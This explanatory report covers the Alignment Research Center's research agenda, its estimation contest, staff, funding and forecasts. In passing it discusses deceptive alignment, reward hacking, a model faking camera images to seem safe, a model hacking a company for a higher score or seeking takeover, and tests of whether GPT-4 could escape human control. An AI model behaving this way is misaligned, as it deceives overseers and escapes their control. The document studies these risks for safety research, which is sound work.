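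At the end of May, ARC opened its estimation problem to competitors with AIcrowd, which runs online research contests. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write the code. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

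Every program has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, so faster hardware doesn't help. For each test network, the score is

mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used / budget),

and lower is better. A program that uses half its budget or less has its error halved. If it goes over budget, the grader replaces its answer with zeros. To stop contestants from tuning programs to the public test networks, AIcrowd planned to decide the final ranking on new ones.

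The prize pool began at $100,000, with $80,000 for the three lowest scores and $20,000 for the algorithm that most advances ARC's work on mechanistic estimation. In June, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced another $50,000 for an intermediate round. That round kept the width at 256 but increased the number of layers from 8 to 32.

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, the final round, the organizers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Under Wu and colleagues' conjecture, the ratio of depth to width matters most. That ratio was 1/32 in the warm-up and 1/8 in Phase 1, and is 1/64 in Phase 2.

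This shows that sampling is still hard to beat in practice on deep networks. It doesn't refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm, not the best one that contestants would find in a few weeks. Phase 1 also used networks far deeper than those on which ARC's own method had done well. If cumulant propagation wins in Phase 2, it will be on networks that the organizers picked partly to suit it.

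The public write-ups include examples of "variations on sampling." In a Phase 1 entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, chosen so that averaging over them is exact for simple polynomials. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference, but that includes credit for unused budget, and its error alone was about 2.7 times lower. The method isn't random, but it still infers the average from examples, which ARC's idea of a mechanistic estimate excludes. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 write-up, describes a blend of three-quarters covariance propagation and one-quarter sampling that did about 25% better than its baseline on the public test networks.

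These entries may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which one contestant compiled from the published write-ups, cites a competitor who scanned 1,405 graded submissions. He found that 864 had scored better than his own and that almost none of those had been described publicly.

AIcrowd opened Phase 2 while it was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks. It set the Phase 2 deadline for 17 October 2026, and one contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

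### Tiny trained networks

Both the paper and the contest deal with untrained networks. ARC had already shown that trained networks are much harder to explain in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that had learned simple tasks. ARC had spent longest on a family of recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and then give the position of the second-largest number. Explaining such a network, in ARC's sense, means estimating its accuracy from its weights.

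The smallest network ARC discussed has 10 parameters, reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and makes a mistake on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. It gives each position a score and picks the position with the higher score. ARC showed that the difference between the scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions the difference always has the right sign. In the other two it has the right sign for every input only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and training had made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. That leaves a thin wedge of inputs that the network gets wrong, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

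Under surprise accounting, this explanation comes to about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing a₀ with a₁ in the first four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thought training had plausibly used about as many bits to select the network, so it counted this as a full understanding. ARC could also build by hand a version that never errs, which works out which number is larger and by how much.

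| Parameters | Numbers read | Accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights | Accuracy of ARC's handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper than sampling | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling | 99% |

The method of checking every region stops working at 432 parameters, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC looked for recognizable parts instead. It found that some neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number excluding one particular position. From these ideas it built a larger network by hand that gets 99% of sequences right. But the ideas accounted for only 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, so ARC still didn't know how that network does the task. Most of the other 11 neurons connect densely to one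 another, and ARC hadn't dealt with the errors in its approximations for the 5.

ARC wrote that matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough, and it challenged others to do so. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters. ARC regarded the analysis by hand as a warm-up because it wants algorithms to find the explanations.

### Winer's five ingredients

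Winer published the fullest account of how ARC hoped to get from here to an aligned system, speaking for himself. In the Alignment Research Center's overview, he listed five things the plan needs:

1. Estimators that work for many kinds of computation and meet the matching sampling principle.
2. A way to spot structure as training adds it to the weights, and to turn it into advice for the estimator.
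3. A way to handle inputs from the real world.
4. Something to align to, meaning a precise function that scores outputs or outcomes.
5. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Winer marked as optional.

Developers would use these to train a model to lower its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, as ARC had proposed in 2025. They would then release the ordinary neural network, since they would no longer need the estimator.

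The results on random MLPs belong to the first ingredient, and ARC compared them to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator for random networks applies to any network before training. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice each time training adjusts the weights. ARC expected this to be much harder, because the advice would have to identify the high-order cumulants that training had made important.

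#### What advice might look like

ARC's best guess was still that advice should be a kind of compression. A random string has no short description, but the only thing worth knowing about it is that it's random. So the useful description of a network's weights might be a distribution from which they look like a typical random draw. For example, if training had shifted every weight in a layer up by the same amount, the advice would record the shift and the estimator could treat the rest as random.

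Winer's example was AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program repeats the entire training, so it is useless as a shortcut. Winer suggested that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

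ARC didn't think the compression idea worked quite as stated. A network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, then use only the result in the rest of its computation. The estimator would then need a description of the scrambled weights, which compressing the original weights might not provide.

#### Why someone has to watch the training

Winer argued that it isn't safe to wait until training is over to look for structure. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique behind ARC's 2024 result that no fast defender can protect general circuits, is possible. If someone rewrote a model's weights this way, no fast analysis of them could reveal anything about the original algorithm beyond the model's outputs. A method that has to work in the worst case therefore can't rely on the finished weights alone. ARC's answer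 is to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

The argument is about what an adversary could do, and ARC's own researchers thought in 2024 that ordinary training was unlikely to obfuscate a network so thoroughly. If Winer is right, developers would have to build the method into a training run from the start, and couldn't use it to check a model that someone else has already trained. He didn't discuss this practical limitation.

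#### Real inputs

Like Christiano, Winer accepted that an estimator has to learn facts about the outside world from samples, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. He thought this was safe because gradient descent has optimized the model to look good to people, possibly by fooling them, but nothing has optimized the world that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

Learning about the inputs separately can also give better estimates. Suppose x comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and a model outputs 1 when x is above 0. To estimate how often the model outputs 1 from T samples, someone could run the model on each sample and average the outputs, or use the samples to estimate the mean and calculate the probability from it. If the true mean is 0, the squared error is about 0.25/T with the first method and 0.16/T with the second. If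 the true mean is −3, the model outputs 1 only about once in 740 tries, and the second method's squared error is nearly 70 times smaller. These gains depend on x being normally distributed. Winer said ARC had spent very little time on real data, but that in recent months the problem had turned from one it didn't know how to approach into a series of bounded technical questions.

#### Something to align to

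Winer considered this the most neglected part of the agenda. No short set of rules captures what people want, so current proposals defer to a person's later judgment. The version he found most plausible would keep the user safe, help her learn about the world, and leave hard questions to her future self. It resembles the 2021 scheme in which a person chose a near-future version of herself to decide. Training would have to reward the system for making the world one she would eventually judge good, but not for influencing that judgment. Winer called this a real technical problem. ARC hadn't worked out how to solve it, and he didn't expect to be able to test any candidate solution for years.

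#### Anomaly detection on hold

Winer wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. But he couldn't say how it would work and didn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the problem aside while it tried to understand why models get low loss in the first place.

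### Christiano's two bets

Winer's overview was still the newest post on the Alignment Research Center's website on 28 September 2026. Christiano, who had by then returned to lead ARC, reduced the plan to two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon.

Christiano thought the first bet, which ARC had been making since 2022, was very likely to be right, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computation. Machine learning is the exception. Someone can measure what fraction of randomly generated math problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict that fraction by analyzing the model. He claimed that such models are more complicated than the systems mathematicians have explained, but not different in kind.

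He called the second bet much riskier and gave it less than even odds. His evidence for it was that mathematicians found and explained thousands of interesting patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behavior, so he hoped it could also find the explanations, once somebody knew how to set up the search.

The 432-parameter network is an awkward case for this bet, because training produced it and people haven't explained it despite substantial effort. The bet could still be right, because Christiano compares two automated searches, and ARC doesn't yet have the second, the search for explanations. But if the bet is right, an automatic method should easily explain a network this small. The network is therefore an easy test to run, and ARC had not passed it when it issued the challenge.

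### Where ELK stands

Winer's plan gives developers only an estimated chance of catastrophe. None of its five ingredients is a reporter like the one in the 2021 report, which the vault's owner could ask whether the diamond was still there.

The advice does part of the reporter's job. Winer's idea was to add each fact the model learns to the advice. Suppose a model discovers that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the model's plan uses that chemical, the estimate of the damage would include the effect on the ozone layer, although nobody asked about it. The methods in the 2021 report had difficulty giving people access to everything the predictor knew within a reasonable computing budget. With advice, the knowledge would go straight into the estimate without anyone having to understand it. Some people had asked Winer whether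 this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction, and he thought that was very loosely correct.

An estimate of how often something bad happens needs a definition of "bad". If the definition relies on camera pictures, even a perfect estimator will rate a plan that fakes them as safe. ARC would need either anomaly detection, to reject pictures that look good for the wrong reason, or a target that a faked picture can't satisfy. Winer used hacked cameras to explain why anomaly detection would be useful. Christiano still believed that explanations would help to define a training objective in terms of the causes behind what people observe, but he hadn't spent much time on the idea recently. He thought the bottleneck would probably be finding explanations at all, and referred readers to an old post for the intuition.

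## Staff, money and ARC's own reports of progress, 2021–2026

Christiano was ARC's only member in April 2021 and hoped to hire perhaps two researchers that year. Mark Xu had joined by 14 December, when ARC published the ELK report and a hiring announcement, according to LessWrong's index of forum posts, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The report's third author, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, which began funding ARC three months later. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on ARC's board. The grants came from people who already knew the work well, so they are weaker evidence of its quality than support from strangers would be.

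### Grants and prizes, 2022

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to ARC, $265,000 for general support, in March 2022. That month ARC announced $274,000 in prizes for the ELK contest, which was more than the grant, so ARC must have had other money too.

ARC also received $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After the exchange collapsed that November, ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside until it could work out how to return it responsibly, which depended on the bankruptcy. ARC might have reconsidered if, for example, the customers had unexpectedly recovered all their money.

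ARC thought returning its FTX grant was an easy decision, because it hadn't spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organizations that had already spent their FTX money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. By 2024, ARC had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

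In November 2022, Open Philanthropy made a second grant to ARC, of $1.25 million over two years. The amount and timing suggest that it replaced the FTX money, though Open Philanthropy described it only as general support. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's database listed these two grants to ARC, totaling $1,515,000. ARC had two teams when it received them and could spend general support on either, so the total doesn't show how much the theory research cost.

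### The evaluations team, 2022–2023

The second team tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2022 Beth Barnes, one of the winners of the ELK contest, advertised for a researcher and a web developer to join it. In March 2023 she published details of the team's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Christopher King wrote that month that ARC had tested whether GPT-4 could escape human control and found that it couldn't.

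The team, known as ARC Evals, published a report in August 2023 on how well language models carry out realistic tasks by themselves. The team later became a separate organization, METR. METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former technical adviser and board member who is no longer connected with it.

Barnes's group ran models and recorded what they did, while the theory team wanted to predict what a model would do in situations that no test had covered. After the two teams separated, ARC did only theory. In June 2023 it advertised for theoretical researchers, and David Matolcsi, who later published the three critical posts, joined that October.

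### Hilton's leadership, 2024–2025

Christiano then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to give guidance on testing and reducing risks. He was later technical lead at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His government work spans two administrations, so he had started before January 2025.

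He still did some work with ARC and co-wrote the May 2026 paper on wide random networks, which came out before he announced his return.

Jacob Hilton took over as leader and by December 2025 was both a researcher and the executive director. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on RLHF, interpretability and scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow.

It is hard to say exactly how many people worked at ARC. In December 2024, LessWrong still listed only Christiano, Xu and Hilton as its researchers, with Kyle Scott in charge of operations. That list was out of date or incomplete, because Matolcsi was on the staff until the following month and Christiano already had his government job. ARC also relied on interns and visitors. Eric Neyman first came as an intern in 2022, the year he co-wrote the paper on the presumption of independence, and he wrote ARC's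 main progress report in 2025. Gabriel Wu and Dmitry Vaintrob also worked there temporarily.

### Christiano's return, 2026

Christiano announced in the summer of 2026 that he was back as executive director. Hilton stayed as vice president of research. Christiano planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research agenda, while advising CAISI one day a week. He expected ARC to grow rapidly and was looking for a chief of staff and someone to lead automation. Another round of hiring for researchers was to follow in a few months.

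In September ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Harshita Khera was the only person listed under operations. Xu and Neyman, Christiano's co-authors on the 2022 paper, were no longer on the list. Christiano was also ARC's president and one of three board members, with Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin.

Five researchers can't cover everything in Winer's plan, and he hoped outside academics would take on some of it. He thought the Alignment Research Center's work on estimators would be easy to divide because each kind of computation is a separate problem. One academic could work on transformers, another on Turing machines, and another on some odd system from condensed matter physics. The work on real data still requires too much background to hand over, though he thought ARC could fix that with some effort. The question of what to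 align a model to is the hardest part to staff, because it requires understanding both ARC's methods and alignment research in general, and Winer thought few people did. He hoped to learn enough to start on it himself.

In September Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI Group PBC. He sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

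In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge every developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. He didn't mention ARC, whose original plan was to develop methods that laboratories like OpenAI would adopt. As ARC's director, he is now in a better position to promote such methods, but he also shares responsibility for overseeing one of the companies ARC hopes to influence.

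### Forecasts and outcomes

ARC's researchers have often said what they expected to achieve, and some of these statements are specific enough to compare with what happened.

| Date | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives every failure story | ARC hasn't found one, but he set no deadline |
| December 2021 | Significant progress by the end of 2022 towards solving ELK or clearly understanding why it is hard | ELK stayed unsolved, and ARC moved to heuristic arguments during 2022 |
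| December 2022 | Significant progress within six months on defining explanations and checking whether they cover a new case | Nobody solved the matrix problems of May 2023, and ARC still had no general estimator in October 2024 |
| October 2025 | Hilton thought his team was close to beating sampling on random networks with several layers | ARC published an algorithm and a proof in May 2026 |
| November 2025 | Results on half-spaces, random networks and a trained second layer ready to publish "in the coming months" | ARC published the first two in May 2026 |
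| May 2026 | The best possible algorithms for the estimation contest avoid sampling | The best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling, which doesn't settle what the best possible algorithm is |
| Summer 2026 | Christiano gave about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals, and a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months if the plan fails | Not yet due |

The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 are hard to score because "significant progress" can mean many things. ARC could argue that it met the 2021 forecast, because by November 2022 it had a clearer idea of why ELK was hard than it had a year earlier, having concluded that a solution would first need a formal account of explanations. But a clear understanding of why a problem is hard should also show what a solution would need to do, and ARC spent the next three years changing what it required of an explanation.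 The December 2022 forecast did worse. Six months later ARC was offering prizes for a narrower problem that stood in its way, and by the end of 2023 it had weakened its requirements because nobody could solve that problem.

Neyman acknowledged in November 2025 that before the matching sampling principle, ARC had no particular benchmark for judging its progress or deciding that a method was good enough. That includes the period of both early forecasts. He also claimed that in 2025 ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since his internship in 2022. Part of the difference may be that progress had become easier to see, since ARC could measure its results in 2025 but not in the earlier years. ARC also hadn't published the new results yet, so readers couldn't check them.

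Six months later, most of the results Neyman had described could be checked. The paper on random networks contains a full proof for polynomial activation functions, where Neyman had only a sketch. The post on random products covers half-spaces, random logical formulas and permanents, as Neyman had promised. The third result, for a network with a trained second layer, is harder to find. ARC's newest posts in September 2026 were on random networks, random products, the contest and Winer's overview of the agenda.

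The missing result matters more than the other two because it concerned ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network. Winer's remark that ARC didn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning structure into advice suggests the work was still unfinished. In 2025, ARC correctly predicted its results for problems without training but overestimated how soon it would have a result for a trained network.

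Almost everyone who has publicly judged ARC's progress works there or used to. Neyman, Hilton and Christiano gave hopeful accounts, and Winer gave a mixed but hopeful one. The two most detailed critics, Matolcsi and Vaintrob, had both spent time at ARC. Outsiders have tested only pieces of the work. Parulekar and Liu repeated the experiments on rare outputs and found that ARC's kind of method did better than ARC had reported. In the contest, AIcrowd runs every entry under the same rules. ARC's proofs don't depend on who judges them, but they cover only untrained networks and other random problems.

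### Christiano's estimate for 2026 and after

Christiano's 10% is the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI systems become so capable that its researchers no longer have anything to contribute. He defined the goals in three parts:

1. ARC can find explanations for the behavior of trained models automatically and efficiently.
2. The methods also work on models trained on real data, by separating what a model has learned about the world from the machinery that uses it.
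3. The explanations give estimates of the quality ARC wants, including answers that sampling could never provide but that should be straightforward for anyone who understood the model.

ARC hadn't achieved any of these when he wrote. It couldn't yet explain its 432-parameter network, and according to Winer it had spent very little time on real data.

Matolcsi recalled that when he worked at ARC, people there usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance. Christiano's estimate is at the bottom of that range, even though ARC had since found a benchmark and beaten sampling on random networks. The comparison is loose, because Matolcsi was recalling several people's views and Christiano agreed that the plan had later become more ambitious. Still, the successes of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have made Christiano more confident than his colleagues had been earlier.

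Christiano also estimated that the next few years of ARC's research, counting some smaller ways it could help, would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If all of that reduction came from the 10% chance of success, success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk on average. Christiano thought success would cut the risk "by a lot", so his estimate probably allows for other people reaching the same result later without ARC.

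The estimate also depends on whether anyone will need ARC's methods. Christiano saw a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he described ARC's approach as the most promising single backup plan for that case. He wrote in a comment that one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that existing methods may be good enough in principle, but an AI takeover could still happen because developers apply them badly. More theory wouldn't help much in that case, and people worried about it would do better to improve how developers use existing methods.

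One reader disputed the 20 to 30% from the opposite direction. He argued that most alignment work at AI companies consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behavior, and that no technique in use today has a chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano replied that he counted this kind of work among the existing techniques and thought it more likely to succeed than the reader did. If the reader is right, the world needs a backup plan more than Christiano thinks, but ARC is no more likely to produce one.

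Christiano gave reasons to work on a backup plan before the main plan fails. He expected other researchers' work to provide months or years of extra time, rather than decades, after existing methods broke down. People would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats, and AI systems might still do poor conceptual research because training had rewarded work that looks good in the short term. He also doubted that watching current methods fail would teach researchers much about what to replace them with. A model that would try to take over a government needn't differ in any interesting way from one that hacks into a company to get a higher score. In 2016, before the transformer existed, he had described roughly what today's AI would look like, and he expected the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be smaller than those of the past ten years.

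These arguments are reasons to work on new methods early, but they aren't evidence that ARC's method is the right one. Christiano's claim that failure would show quickly is more useful, because other people can hold him to it. He wrote that ARC was now making a specific technical bet that could turn out to be false, and that if it fails there is a significant probability that ARC will figure this out within 6 to 12 months, which would be roughly between early 2027 and the end of that summer. He didn't say which result would count as failure. Winer came closer when he wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag. The tiny trained networks that ARC has published are obvious examples to try, and anyone can check whether ARC has explained them.

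ARC may not have much longer than 6 to 12 months. In September, Christiano estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He thought AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. By November he was more worried. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November 16 (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. ARC's 6 to 12 months would end during that year, and even if the work went well, ARC would still have to scale its explanation method from small networks to the largest models in use.
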